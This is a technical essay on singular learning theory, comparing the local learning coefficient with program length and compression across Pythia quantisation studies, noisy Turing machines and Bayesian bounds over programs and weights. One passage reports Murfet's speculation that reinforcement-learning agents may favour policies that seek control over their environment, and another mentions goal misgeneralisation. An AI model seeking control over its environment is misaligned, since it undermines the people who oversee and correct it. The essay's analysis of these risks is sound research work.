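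The sender's message is longer than it would be if the sender knew the true distribution. The excess is λ log n to leading order, and the next term is the same discount for multiplicity as in the free energy. With a million data points, the excess is about 10,000 bits for a regular model with 1,000 weights, and would be about 1,000 bits for a singular model of the same size with λ = 50.

The code words in step 2 are short for hypotheses that take up a large volume of the architecture's weight space, with volume converted to bits as in the toy network with 20 one-bit weights. The construction doesn't refer to programs, and Urdshals and colleagues state openly that they count a hypothesis as simple if it is simple by the model's own bias.

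Lau and colleagues constructed a case in which the two kinds of simplicity come apart. Their model has one weight w between 0 and 1 and computes

f(x) = w⁸ f1(x) + (1 − w⁸) f2(x)

where f1 is the identity function and f2 is a random lookup table. Near w = 0 the model computes the table, and its squared error grows only as w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. Near w = 1 it computes the identity, the error grows as the square of the distance from 1, and λ = 1/2. If the average squared difference between f1 and f2 is 1 and the tolerance is again 2^−20, the table takes up 42 per cent of the weight's range, or 1.25 bits. The identity takes up about 0.012 per cent, or 13 bits. The program for the identity is a few characters long, while the table can be as large as one likes.

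The example is consistent with the half of the coding theorem that carries over to networks, because the table has a short program given the architecture, which contains the table. But it shows that a preference for low learning coefficients cannot by itself explain why networks prefer functions with short programs. Lau and colleagues accept this point, which Joar Skalse had made in a criticism of SLT. They add that their example is contrived, since the weights of a real network behave more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. They think the LLC might depend little on the architecture across some broad class of networks, but leave the question open.

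### Quantising the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues compared the LLC with practical compression in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order. They quantised each checkpoint by rounding every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced levels. They set any weight beyond a cut-off to the cut-off value, and chose the cut-off to keep the loss as low as possible. They then reduced the number of levels and recorded the smallest number that kept the increase in loss within 0.5, where a larger number means that the checkpoint is harder to compress.

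Checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC needed more levels. The relationship was close to a straight line over a large part of training, with R² values (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of 0.98 or more. Other loss limits gave curves of a similar shape.

These lines cover only part of training. The study starts at training step 2,000, and it stops at step 90,000 because the original training runs seemed unstable after that. For the models with 14 and 70 million weights, the step-90,000 checkpoint is also missing because the quantisation procedure failed on it. The fits exclude some of the remaining checkpoints, shown as faded points in the plots, and Urdshals and colleagues give no rule for which ones to exclude. A high R² is weaker evidence of a linear relationship if one selects the straight part of a curve after seeing it.

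They tried other ways of damaging or shrinking the models too:

| Method | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| Quantisation with the cut-off at the largest weight | Levels needed rise with the LLC, but lines fit less well |
| Factorisation (replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones) | Share of weights needed mostly rises, but levels off late in training for the 6.9-billion-weight model |
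| Noise in proportion to each weight | Tolerated noise mostly falls as the LLC rises |
| Noise of the same size for every weight | No simple pattern, probably because the weights change in size during training |
| Pruning (removing random attention heads, then briefly retraining) | Loss curves too jagged to compare |

Most of these results are in the expected direction, but training time could explain much of the agreement. In most of the models, the LLC estimate and the number of levels both rise smoothly during training. Urdshals and colleagues note that the curves look much the same whether the number of levels is plotted against the training step or the LLC. Any other quantity that rose steadily during training might therefore fit about as well. A stricter test would compare models at the same stage of training whose LLCs differ for some other reason.

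An early checkpoint and a late one would have almost the same program length, although the late one is more complex by both the LLC and quantisation. On a universal machine with Pythia's training code and data built in, a short program could rerun the training and stop at a chosen step, provided the arithmetic is exactly reproducible. Specifying which of the 143,000 steps to stop at takes at most 18 bits.

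### Levels or bits

The derivation connects quantisation to the LLC through volume. Rounding to a grid with spacing h places the weights in a cell of volume h^d, where d is the number of weights. Urdshals and colleagues require this cell to be no larger than the low-loss region, and obtain

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) log2(1/ε)

The number of bits is the logarithm of the number of levels, so if the number of bits increases linearly with the LLC, the number of levels must increase exponentially. But the reported linear fits use the number of levels. Urdshals and colleagues describe the fit as what the formula implies, and elsewhere describe compressibility as measured in bits, so they seem to have overlooked the difference.

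The mismatch is hard to detect from R² alone. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced points on an exact exponential has an R² of about 0.99 if the levels double over the range, and about 0.97 if they quadruple. So the data may be compatible with the formula, but the good fit in levels does not confirm it.

The size of the effect is a more serious problem. Since λ cannot exceed d/2, the formula gives at most half a bit per weight at a tolerance of 0.5, but even two levels take a whole bit. The formula is meant for tiny tolerances and ignores constants, which must dominate at a tolerance this large.

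The volume condition is also weaker than rounding requires, because a cell can have a small enough volume and still extend outside the low-loss region. For example, if the loss is w1², the tolerance is 2^−20, and there are two weights, each in an interval of length 1, then the low-loss volume is about 2^−10. The condition therefore permits a square cell with sides of 2^−5, or 5 bits per weight. Rounding w1 on that grid can produce a loss of 2^−12, which is 256 times the tolerance. To stay within the tolerance, w1 needs 9 bits, and a grid with equal spacing then uses 9 bits for w2 as well, though w2 doesn't affect the loss. Urdshals and colleagues call this part of the argument less formal. The correlation is an empirical finding that the theorem about two-part codes does not explain.

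### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a language model. Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling weights near the trained values and measuring how much the loss rises on average. If the low-loss volume scales as ε^λ and they sample weights with probability proportional to exp(−t × loss), the average loss of the samples is λ/t above the minimum, so multiplying the average rise by t gives λ. Here t is an inverse temperature, so a larger t keeps the samples closer to the minimum.

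The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). As in SGD, each step moves the weights down the gradient of the loss on a small batch, but it also pulls them back towards the trained values with strength γ and adds random noise. Watanabe proved that t = n/log n gives the right leading terms of the free energy.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices and whose exact coefficient is known. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. On an image network trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower LLC estimates and better test accuracy. The true LLC of that network is unknown, so only comparisons between the estimates are meaningful. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that existing convergence proofs for such samplers generally do not cover losses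 this degenerate, although the samplers recover real information about deep linear networks.

The estimates for Pythia were made with very different settings from those for the larger deep linear networks. Those networks had a million data points, which makes t about 72,000, and Lau and colleagues ran the sampler for 50,000 steps and discarded the first 90 per cent. For Pythia, Urdshals and colleagues set t to 30 and ran each of four chains for 100 or 200 steps. Watanabe's rule gives a value of 30 for about 150 data points. Urdshals and colleagues report that the theoretically correct temperature did not give stable estimates.

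Urdshals and colleagues estimate learning coefficients in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, and they call these values unrealistic. With t = 30, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled networks had an average loss 3.3 nats per token above the trained model's. That is far more than the 0.5 allowed in quantisation, and such networks can hardly count as near-optimal. Urdshals and colleagues compare only checkpoints of the same model with the same settings, hoping that the errors affect all the checkpoints alike.

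Later work gives reasons to be cautious about even these comparisons. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the estimate for a single trained model changed log-linearly with γ, the strength of the pull towards the trained weights. Researchers still choose such settings largely by looking at how the loss changes during sampling, and *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) leaves the robustness of that procedure to future work.

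The estimate also subtracts the loss at the trained weights, which assumes that they are at a minimum. Weights from the middle of training usually are not. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows that on a slope with no curvature the estimate is negative, and its size depends on how tightly the sampler is held near its starting point. Cai instead uses the variance of the loss, which needs no baseline but is affected by noise. In small MNIST networks, random variation between evaluation batches accounted for 77.5 per cent of the raw variance at one checkpoint.

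Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) report the most direct check on Pythia in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, which tests the billion-weight model on closing nested brackets. Under standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they made the pull toward the trained weights strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only that pull and carried no information about the loss.

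Ji and colleagues therefore measured each attention head and feedforward block separately, within a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same. In theory the estimate should level off at λ as t rises, but its main part, which they calculated from curvature, grew about sixteenfold over the last hundredfold increase in the product of t and the squared sampling radius. The model has directions of every degree of curvature, so the number that count as constrained depends on the curvature threshold one chooses. Corrections for the loss not being quadratic were typically 0.03 per cent of the estimate at an intermediate setting. So on this task, an LLC estimate that stays near the trained network is mostly a count of curved directions at a chosen resolution. These results cover one model and one artificial task.

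### What the theorem assumes

The theorem behind the two-part code assumes that the data points are independent samples from one distribution. Words in a text are not independent, so Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each full context window as one data point. This fits the way a training program feeds in text, but the windows are still not generated independently.

The theorem also assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. Watanabe's free energy formula does not need this, but it does need a related condition on how the loss varies near the best weights, and Lau and colleagues are unsure whether real data satisfy it. The proof of the theorem also requires every possible outcome to have a fixed minimum probability under the model.

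The term λ log n dominates the bounded remainder only when n is large enough, and for a network with a billion weights that may take far more data than anyone has. If one solution has the same λ as another but is 100 times as sharply curved in a billion directions, it takes 3.3 billion more bits to describe, and the formula puts these bits in the remainder. A lower LLC therefore guarantees a larger share of the posterior only as n goes to infinity. In a real network, the goal with the lower LLC could have the smaller share.

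Urdshals and colleagues also say that their framework does not yet account for abilities gained through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the methods developers usually use to turn a language model into an agent. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) begins to address this gap by applying the same estimator to an agent's regret, which is how far its reward falls short of the best achievable, instead of to the loss.

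## Noisy Turing machines with equal program length and unequal learning coefficients

Comparing the learning coefficient of a network's weights with program length means comparing two different descriptions of a function, because the weights are not a program in the ordinary sense. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) avoids this mismatch by making programs themselves the points of the weight space. These programs are Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. Each program has both a length and a learning coefficient λ, and programs of equal length can have different values of λ.

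### Turning programs into points in a continuous space

A Turing machine has a fixed set of states and a table of rules. For each state and tape symbol, a rule gives the symbol to write, the next state, and whether to move left, move right or stay. A universal machine can run any such table by looking up the matching rule at every step. Murfet and Troiani fix the symbols and states in advance, so all their programs have tables of the same size. A program that needs only a few rules leaves the rest of its table unused, like the unread bits after a short program on a random tape.

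Replacing each entry with a probability distribution over its possible values makes the space continuous. For example, an entry of "accept" might become "accept" with probability 0.99 and "reject" with probability 0.01. An ordinary program puts all the probability of each entry on one value. Nearby points are noisy versions of that program, and their coordinates are the probabilities of particular misreadings.

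The universal machine draws a new sample each time it uses an entry, so it may misread the entry once and read it correctly the next time. If it uses the result of an earlier step twice, it recomputes that step with new samples. Murfet and Troiani call this noise model unusual and derive it from linear logic, which tracks how often a proof uses each assumption.

The learning task is to infer a program from input strings and their correct yes-or-no answers. The machine's state after a fixed number of steps is its answer. Let p(x, w) be the probability of a wrong answer on input x when the misreadings have probabilities w. Near a correct program, the loss rises above its minimum in proportion to

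H(w) = Σ q(x) p(x, w)²

up to constant factors, which do not affect λ. Here q(x) is the frequency of input x. The square appears because Murfet and Troiani mix a little random error into both the data and the predictions. Without it, the loss would rise in proportion to p itself and every λ would double, but the ranking of programs would stay the same.

### Unused entries and corrected entries

Suppose that misreading a certain entry just once gives the wrong answer. If the probability w of misreading it is small, the probability of a wrong answer is proportional to w, and H is proportional to w². In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview by Filan (2024), Murfet says that λ is D/2 when the loss is a sum of D squares. Each such misreading therefore adds 1/2 to λ.

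If the program never uses the entry, w has no effect on the loss and adds nothing to λ. With a million data points, the leading terms of the free energy formula imply that lowering λ by 1/2 makes the region around a program about 1,000 times as probable. The posterior therefore favours programs that use fewer entries. The Solomonoff prior similarly favours shorter programs, but by a fixed factor of 2 per bit, whereas the posterior's factor grows with the amount of data.

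Program length does not determine λ, though, because used entries can add different amounts to it. Suppose the machine consults an entry three times and takes a majority vote. A wrong answer then requires two misreadings, which have a probability of about 3w², so H is proportional to w⁴ and the entry adds only 1/4 to λ. To keep H below 10^−8 without the vote, the entry needs a misreading probability below 0.0001, which takes 13.3 bits to specify under a uniform prior. With the vote, the probability can be as high as 0.0058, which takes 7.4 bits.

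In general, if the answer survives any s misreadings of an entry, p shrinks at least as fast as w^(s+1). H shrinks at least as fast as the square of that, so the entry adds at most

1/(2(s + 1))

to λ. An earlier version of the argument gave the weaker bound 1/(s + 2), which is 1/3 instead of 1/4 when s = 1. (These figures are for an entry with one possible wrong value. An entry with two wrong values has two misreading probabilities.)

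Murfet and Troiani prove the bound for sets of misreadings. If only the d_J misreadings in a chosen set can occur, and the program still gives the right answer despite any combination of up to C of them, then λ is at most d_J/(2(C + 1)). The restriction to a chosen set is necessary because no program can correct every misreading. The machine's answer is the state it enters at the last step, so misreading the entry that gives that state then always produces a wrong answer.

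Two programs of the same length can therefore compute the same function and still receive different posterior weights. For example, two programs might have tables of equal size, each with ten possible misreadings that affect the answer. In the first program, any one of these misreadings is enough to give a wrong answer, so λ is 5. The second program still gives the right answer after any single misreading from a group of four, so its λ is at most 6 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 4. With a million data points, the leading terms make the second program about a million times as probable. Kolmogorov complexity cannot distinguish the two programs, because it is a property of the function they both compute.

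The comparison applies to large datasets, and Murfet and Troiani expect the smaller terms of the free energy to matter a good deal for programs.

### The detectA machine

Murfet and Troiani work through a small program, detectA, which accepts a string if it contains an A. It starts in the reject state at the first symbol, moves right past each B, and switches to accept when it finds an A. They run it for two steps on the strings A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB. The last column of the table lists the entries that can change the answer if the universal machine misreads them just once.

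| Symbol read | State | Symbol written | Next state | Move | Sensitive entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank | reject | blank | reject | stay | next state |
| blank | accept | blank | accept | stay | none |
| A | reject | A | accept | stay | next state |
| A | accept | A | accept | stay | next state |
| B | reject | B | reject | right | next state, move |
| B | accept | B | accept | stay | none |

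Each rule has five possible misreadings (two wrong symbols, one wrong state and two wrong moves), which makes 30 in total. Only six can change the answer on their own, one for each sensitive state and two for the sensitive move. If only the other 24 can occur, the theorem limits λ to at most 24/4 = 6, half the value it would have if each of them added 1/2.

Murfet and Troiani make no claim about λ when all 30 misreadings can occur, but the same reasoning puts it between 3 and 9. The six sensitive misreadings add 1/2 each, and the other 24 add at most 1/4 each. The maximum λ for a table of this size is 15.

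The machine is robust mostly because two steps on short strings hardly use these entries, which has little to do with error correction in the engineering sense. For instance, the machine never starts on a blank, and nothing it has written matters after it accepts. Some pairs of misreadings change the answer, so not all the entries are completely irrelevant.

An automated search in earlier work found a second program for the same task, which erases symbols and moves left after accepting. Murfet and Troiani compare the two programs on a single misreading, of which state comes next when the machine reads an A in the reject state. This misreading adds 1/2 to λ in both programs. They do not calculate the rest of the second program's coefficient, so the example does not show that the posterior gives more weight to one program than the other.

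### Whether correction pays for itself

A program needs extra rules to correct errors, and the universal machine can misread those rules too. Suppose a program has 100 sensitive misreadings, so that λ is 50. Running it three times and taking a vote could reduce the contribution of those misreadings to 25, while the voting rules would add at most 1/2 for each possible misreading of them. Voting would lower λ if the voting rules had fewer than 50 possible misreadings.

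This assumes that one misreading can spoil only one of the three runs. But in a Turing machine, a wrong state or move may also send the program to the wrong part of its table or make it overwrite the results of an earlier run. Murfet and Troiani consider voting promising if something protects the voting mechanism from errors, but they leave the unprotected case open. We therefore do not yet know whether the most probable programs are short and fragile or somewhat longer and robust.

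### Dependence on the universal machine

The learning coefficient also depends on the universal machine that runs the program. Murfet and Troiani describe a universal machine that recognises part of a particular program, looks up the result in a built-in table and skips the computation. Errors in the skipped part then have no effect, so the loss no longer reflects that part's structure. Expressing the universal machine differently in linear logic could also change the loss.

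Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the choice of universal machine, but the invariance theorem limits the disagreement between two such machines to a constant. Nobody has proved a counterpart for λ, and Murfet and Troiani say it is unclear what such a theorem could state. They think it is unreasonable to expect each program to have one correct geometry, because a program's internal structure depends on how a machine executes it.

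The preference for short programs probably depends less on these choices than the preference for robust ones does. Murfet and Troiani note that changing unused bits will often not affect the loss under other ways of adding noise either. The finer relationship between λ and a program's structure requires a noise model in which changing a coordinate corresponds to a meaningful error in the computation.

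### Skalse's criticism and Murfet's reply

Murfet had already debated the relationship between λ and program length with Joar Skalse, whose post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) argues that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalise. Skalse thinks networks generalise because they favour functions of low Kolmogorov complexity. A Bayesian learner's prior over weights and its parameter-function map determine which functions it favours. SLT's main theorems hold for a very wide range of priors and maps, including ones that favour complicated functions, so the theorems alone cannot explain why networks favour simple ones.

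Skalse illustrates this with a model that has 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ1x⁴ + θ2θ3x³ + θ4θ5θ6x² + θ7θ8θ9θ10x + θ11θ12θ13θ14θ15

The functions f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both fit the single data point x = 1, y = 1 perfectly. Skalse says that x⁴ has the lower learning coefficient, even though the constant function seems simpler, because more directions in parameter space leave x⁴ unchanged.

The example does favour x⁴, but through the multiplicity rather than λ. A product of several parameters is close to zero whenever any one of them is, so longer products are easier to make small. To compute x⁴, the model needs the products of two, three, four and five parameters to be zero. To compute 1, it needs θ1 and the products of two, three and four parameters to be zero. If the data contain enough different inputs to determine all five coefficients, the volume of parameters within a loss of ε shrinks as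 ε^(5/2) (log 1/ε)^10 around x⁴ and as ε^(5/2) (log 1/ε)^6 around 1, so both functions have λ = 5/2 and differ only in multiplicity. Skalse's general point still holds, because the random lookup table that Lau and colleagues constructed has a much lower λ than the identity function.

In the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet accepted that one can build such models but replied that the learning coefficient λ was never meant to measure program length. Kolmogorov complexity covers the whole program, whereas λ measures how much information it takes to make an almost correct setting of the weights slightly more accurate. A model could make that refinement easy near x² and hard near a constant function, regardless of which has the shorter program.

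Murfet thinks SLT comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data points can generalise at all, but agreed that it does not explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Skalse replied that the second point was exactly the criticism. Murfet also conceded that some introductory posts about SLT had given readers the wrong impression.

They still disagreed about how much SLT contributes to the second question. Murfet pointed to a formula of Watanabe's, in which the expected error on new data is roughly

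G = L0 + (λ + ν)/n

where L0 is the loss at the best weights, n is the number of data points and ν, the singular fluctuation, is another quantity from SLT. To explain why networks generalise, one would then need to explain why L0, λ and ν are low on natural data. Skalse accepted that this is a real advance but expected more from studying the parameter-function map directly. Foré, in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, replied that such a study could itself count as part of SLT.

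Skalse also objected that SLT describes the limit of infinite data, where classical learning theory already explains generalisation. Murfet answered that only experiments can show whether the formulas work for realistic amounts of data, and that the formulas had worked surprisingly well in small models.

Another commenter gave the best argument in the thread for a connection with simplicity. Suppose a network with three hidden units generates the data and a network with four learns them. The fourth unit can duplicate another unit and share its output weight in any proportion, or it can have an output weight of zero and arbitrary input weights. This freedom lowers λ, much as unused table entries do for a Turing machine. But it favours functions that small networks can compute, which is different from favouring short programs. For example, a function that needs a thousand units still has a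 short program if a simple formula gives their weights.

Another suggestion was that learning coefficients in different architectures might agree up to a constant, as program lengths do in different languages. Skalse pointed out that this would be trivially true, because the coefficient λ has a minimum and a maximum within each architecture. To be useful, the claim would have to be that different architectures rank functions similarly.

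Little of the dispute about program length remains. Skalse agreed that the polynomial model is pathological and that low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks, and Murfet agreed that SLT does not prove this correlation. An argument that training will favour a goal because it has a short program therefore needs evidence about the architecture, and SLT cannot replace that evidence.

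### Error correction in neural networks

Nobody knows whether neural network training favours error correction. One possible sign that it does is that transformers have backup heads, which are attention heads that take over when researchers disable another head. Murfet and Troiani also cite work linking a network's sensitivity to internal errors with its performance on new data, and work suggesting that evolution under noise produces error-correcting codes. None of this work measures whether error correction lowers a network's learning coefficient.

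The result for Turing machines may not carry over to neural networks, because it relies on independent misreadings. A network whose weight has changed uses the same wrong value throughout a computation, so repeating the computation does not help. Other weights have to provide the protection, and they also add to λ. If the output gets worse only when two weights are both wrong, the loss is w1²w2², which has the same λ as the loss w1², where w1 has no backup and w2 is unused. The backup raises only the multiplicity, which increases posterior weight less than a lower λ would.

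No one has proved that SGD finds the networks the posterior favours, as Murfet acknowledged in the interview with Filan. A proof that the posterior favours robust networks would therefore not show that SGD finds them.

Murfet has also speculated that an agent trained by reinforcement learning may not need as precise a policy if it controls its environment, because it can correct the effects of its mistakes. A low learning coefficient might then favour policies that seek control, even when they do not have the shortest programs.

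## Learning over bounded programs compared with learning over weights

Murfet and Troiani turned programs into points of a continuous space. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) keeps programs and weights separate and compares two Bayesian learners, one that averages over short programs and one that averages over a network's weight settings. AIT is algorithmic information theory, the study of program length. If the two learners predicted about equally well, choosing between them would matter little more than the choice of programming language. Bushnaq proves similar error bounds for both, but it is harder to tell whether they favour the same functions.

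### A bound for short, fast programs

The learner receives inputs one at a time, predicts a yes-or-no label for each, and then sees the actual label. Its error is the label's code length, −log2 p bits, where p is the probability it gave that label. A coin-flip guess therefore has an error of 1 bit. The learner starts with a uniform prior over all programs of some fixed length, on a machine that stops any program that exceeds a set time or memory limit. After each label, it reweights the programs by Bayes' rule. A program that needs only k bits gets at least 2^−k of the prior, because the unused bits can take any value without changing what the program does.

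For any program that runs within the limits, Bushnaq shows that

expected total error of the learner ≤ k + expected total error of the program

where k is the length of the program's shortest version. If some 500-bit program predicts well, the learner's total error is at most 500 bits higher than the program's, whether it makes a thousand predictions or a billion.

If programs have no time or memory limits, the bound applies to the program that generated the labels, and that program's only error comes from randomness in the labels. Limits may exclude this program because it is too slow. The learner then does about as well as the best fast approximation, which may be poor.

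The choice of universal machine still changes the bound by only a constant, provided the time and memory limits are generous enough. One machine can simulate t steps of another in roughly t log t steps, using a constant factor more memory. If the simulating machine has that much time and memory, the bound increases only by the length of the simulation program.

### The same bound for weights

For a network, the prior is uniform over a box in weight space, though Bushnaq notes that the argument also works for a Gaussian. Choose any setting of the weights as a reference network, and choose a tolerance ε. Then collect all the settings that match the reference network's log-probabilities to within ε bits, for both labels and on every possible input. C is minus log2 of their share of the prior. For N predictions,

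expected total error of the learner ≤ C + Nε + expected total error of the reference network

C takes the place of program length, and the tolerance is needed because the weights are continuous.

The proof is short:

1. Multiply the probabilities that the learner gave to the labels it saw. By Bayes' rule, the product equals the average, over the prior, of the probability that each weight setting gives to the whole sequence of labels.
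2. Drop every setting outside the matching region. This can only lower the average.
3. The region has a share of 2^−C, and each setting in it gives every label at least 2^−ε times the probability that the reference network gives.
4. The learner therefore gives the whole sequence at least 2^−C × 2^−Nε times the reference network's probability. Taking −log2 of both sides gives the bound.

Suppose C is 1,000 bits, the tolerance is 0.001 and the learner makes 10,000 predictions. Its total error can exceed the reference network's by at most 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 bits, or 0.101 bits per prediction. With a million predictions, the limit is 2,000 bits, or 0.002 per prediction. Reducing the tolerance to 0.0001 would lower the limit by 9 bits in the first case and 900 in the second, but it would also shrink the region and raise C. A smaller tolerance is therefore more worthwhile when there are more data.

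### Every input or the average training input

The volume in SLT also consists of weight settings that make nearly the same predictions, but SLT averages the difference in predictions over the training distribution, while Bushnaq's C requires a close match on every input. SLT compares each setting with the true label probabilities, whereas C compares it with a reference network that may be imperfect.

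Bushnaq's example is a classifier that learns to recognise animals from outdoor photographs and then has to classify indoor ones. Suppose one training photograph in a million is indoors, and a weight setting gives the true label on indoor photographs 10 bits less log-probability than it should. This adds only 0.00001 bits to the average error, so at a tolerance of 0.001 the setting still belongs to SLT's region. The setting does not count towards C, because its indoor predictions are too far from the reference network's.

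If the reference network matches the true probabilities, every setting that counts towards C also belongs to SLT's region at the same tolerance. The volume used for C is then no larger than SLT's volume, so C is at least −log2 of SLT's volume. Bushnaq suggests near the end of the post that C would tend to be smaller, but this looks like a slip.

The requirement can be very strict. For example, a model with one weight w might give the label "yes" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). If x can be arbitrarily large, any change in w changes the log-probability for some x by more than the tolerance, so C is infinite. If x has a maximum, C is finite, but raising the maximum tenfold adds about 3.3 bits to C. Bushnaq recommends leaving out inputs that the learner will never receive, such as images above a certain brightness.

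Nobody has a practical way to measure C for a large network. Bushnaq asks whether C grows in proportion to log2(1/ε) for small tolerances, as SLT's volume does, and whether the sampling methods for learning coefficients could estimate C. Those methods measure average loss on training data, so they would at least need a way to search for the inputs on which two networks differ most.

### What the bound allows after the inputs change

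The bound holds however the inputs are chosen, even if they change partway through. But it limits only the total error, not when the errors occur. In the example with 1,010 extra bits, the last 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs could be of a new kind, and the learner could make nearly all its extra errors on them, averaging about 1 bit per prediction, which is no better than flipping a coin.

Suppose, for example, that only two functions in the prior fit the training labels, and both always predict with certainty. The intended function has a C of 20 bits and its rival has a C of 10 bits. After training, the rival is 1,024 times as probable. On the first input where the two disagree, the learner gives the correct label a probability of about 1 in 1,000, an error of 10 bits. That label rules out the rival, and the learner makes no more mistakes. Its errors during training also came to 10 bits, so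 the total is exactly the 20 bits that the bound allows.

The learner recovers only because it receives the correct label. If the developers stop training before the learner receives an input on which the two functions disagree, it makes the same 10-bit error on every such input, and the bound no longer applies. Bushnaq's result therefore does not rule out goal misgeneralisation in a network with fixed weights.

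### From networks to programs

To compare the two priors, Bushnaq proposes two conjectures, one for each direction of translation. The first is that learning over programs does nearly as well as learning over weights:

error of the program learner ≤ C + length of a program for the architecture + N(ε + ε′) + error of the reference network

Here ε′ allows for rounding when a digital machine simulates real-valued weights. The machine also needs enough time and memory for the simulation. Bushnaq expects something like this to be true because a universal machine can simulate any network architecture with a program of fixed length.

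Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, proved a version for a machine with no limits on time or memory. Their program reads random bits to choose weights with increasing precision. It starts with the whole weight space as one cell and repeatedly moves to a smaller cell inside the current one, with probability proportional to the smaller cell's share of the prior. Before the t-th data point, the cell is so small that all the weights in it agree on the log-probability of any outcome to within 1/t² nats. The program then draws the data point using the weights at the cell's centre.

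Because the precision keeps improving, the discrepancies add up to at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 nats, or about 2.4 bits, however many data points there are. Bushnaq's fixed tolerance instead contributes Nε, which grows with the number of data points. Troiani and Murfet conclude that the code length of any data under the Solomonoff prior exceeds the Bayesian code length under the network's prior by at most 2.4 bits plus the length of the program, which includes a description of the architecture. They assume that the model is computable, that its predictions change smoothly with the weights, and that every outcome has at least some fixed minimum probability.

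For independent data that satisfy Watanabe's conditions, the Bayesian code length contains the term λ log n, so the learning coefficient λ appears in an upper bound on the Solomonoff code length. The Solomonoff code may be much shorter than this bound. For Lau and colleagues' model with the built-in lookup table, the additive constant in the bound is large because it includes the length of the table's description.

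### From programs to networks

The reverse conjecture is that learning over weights does nearly as well as learning over programs:

error of the network learner ≤ program length + bits to specify the universal machine in the weights + Nε + error of the program

Arguments that rely on a goal having a short program need something like this to be true. Bushnaq thinks it is probably false for arbitrary architectures, because the proof's definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials.

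Low-degree polynomials can't represent some rules that have short programs. For example, a program of a few characters can label a number between 0 and 100 "yes" if its whole-number part is odd and "no" otherwise. A polynomial that is positive for "yes" and negative for "no" would have to change sign 99 times, but a polynomial of degree 10 can change sign at most ten times. No setting of its coefficients follows the rule, so its total error keeps growing with the number of predictions, and no constant bounds the gap between its error and that of learning over programs. A polynomial of degree 99 could follow the rule, but only with precisely balanced coefficients, which make up a small share of a uniform prior.

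Bushnaq at first expected the conjecture to hold for any architecture that can simulate a universal machine with limited time and memory, such as recurrent networks or Transformers with chain of thought. But the attempted proof for Transformers ran into a problem with unused weights. Unlike the unread bits after a program, unused weights still take part in the network's arithmetic, and it is hard to ensure that the result stays the same whatever values they take.

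Suppose a network stores each bit of a program in one rectifier unit. A short program leaves many units unused. A very negative bias switches an unused unit off, and its other weights can then vary quite freely, as long as they do not become large enough to switch it on again. But the bias must stay very negative, so the unit still takes some bits to describe.

Suppose a network has 1,000 units, and each spare unit takes 1 bit while each unit in use takes 4. A program of k bits that uses k units then takes 4k + (1,000 − k) = 1,000 + 3k bits. The 1,000 is the same for every program, so it cancels when programs are compared, but the factor of 3 remains. One additional bit of program therefore makes a function 8 times less probable, compared with 2 times on a universal machine. Bushnaq's constructions all had such a factor above 1. They give only upper bounds on C, because other weight settings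 might compute the same function with fewer bits, so the conjecture could still be true for Transformers.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) found much closer agreement with program length by considering the smallest weights that can compute a function instead of the volume of all the weights that do. Musat studied looped Transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly, with weights restricted to a fixed grid of values. For a function with a program length of K bits, the smallest possible sum of squared weights, in units of the squared grid spacing, approaches K/log2 K as K grows. Each non-zero weight encodes about log2 K bits, mainly through its position in the network.

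For a program of a million bits, this formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights. The construction in Musat's proof would need about 376,000 at that size, so the formula is accurate only for much longer programs. It cannot rank two goals whose programs differ by 20 bits.

The result suggests that weight decay would favour short programs if training found the best possible network. Musat also examines volume, using ever larger networks whose weights are drawn independently from one distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with small weights become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost all the networks never output anything. Musat concludes that common weight priors probably do not match the Solomonoff prior in these networks, but leaves open whether the distributions with many non-zero weights could still produce a reasonable prior over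 programs.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) cites a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues about ordinary feedforward networks. It shows that functions a narrow network can compute take up a disproportionately large part of a wide network's weight space. Narrow networks can encode small circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates, but Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet known whether the preference extends to all short programs. A circuit has no loops, so a short program that runs for a long time may need a very large circuit.

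### A rule applied many times

A program can apply the same rule t times by stating the rule once and putting it in a loop, which takes about log2 t bits for the number of repetitions. In a network without recurrence or shared layers, each layer has its own weights. If each layer applies the rule once, the network needs t copies of the rule, and a prior that treats the weights as independent counts the bits for every copy.

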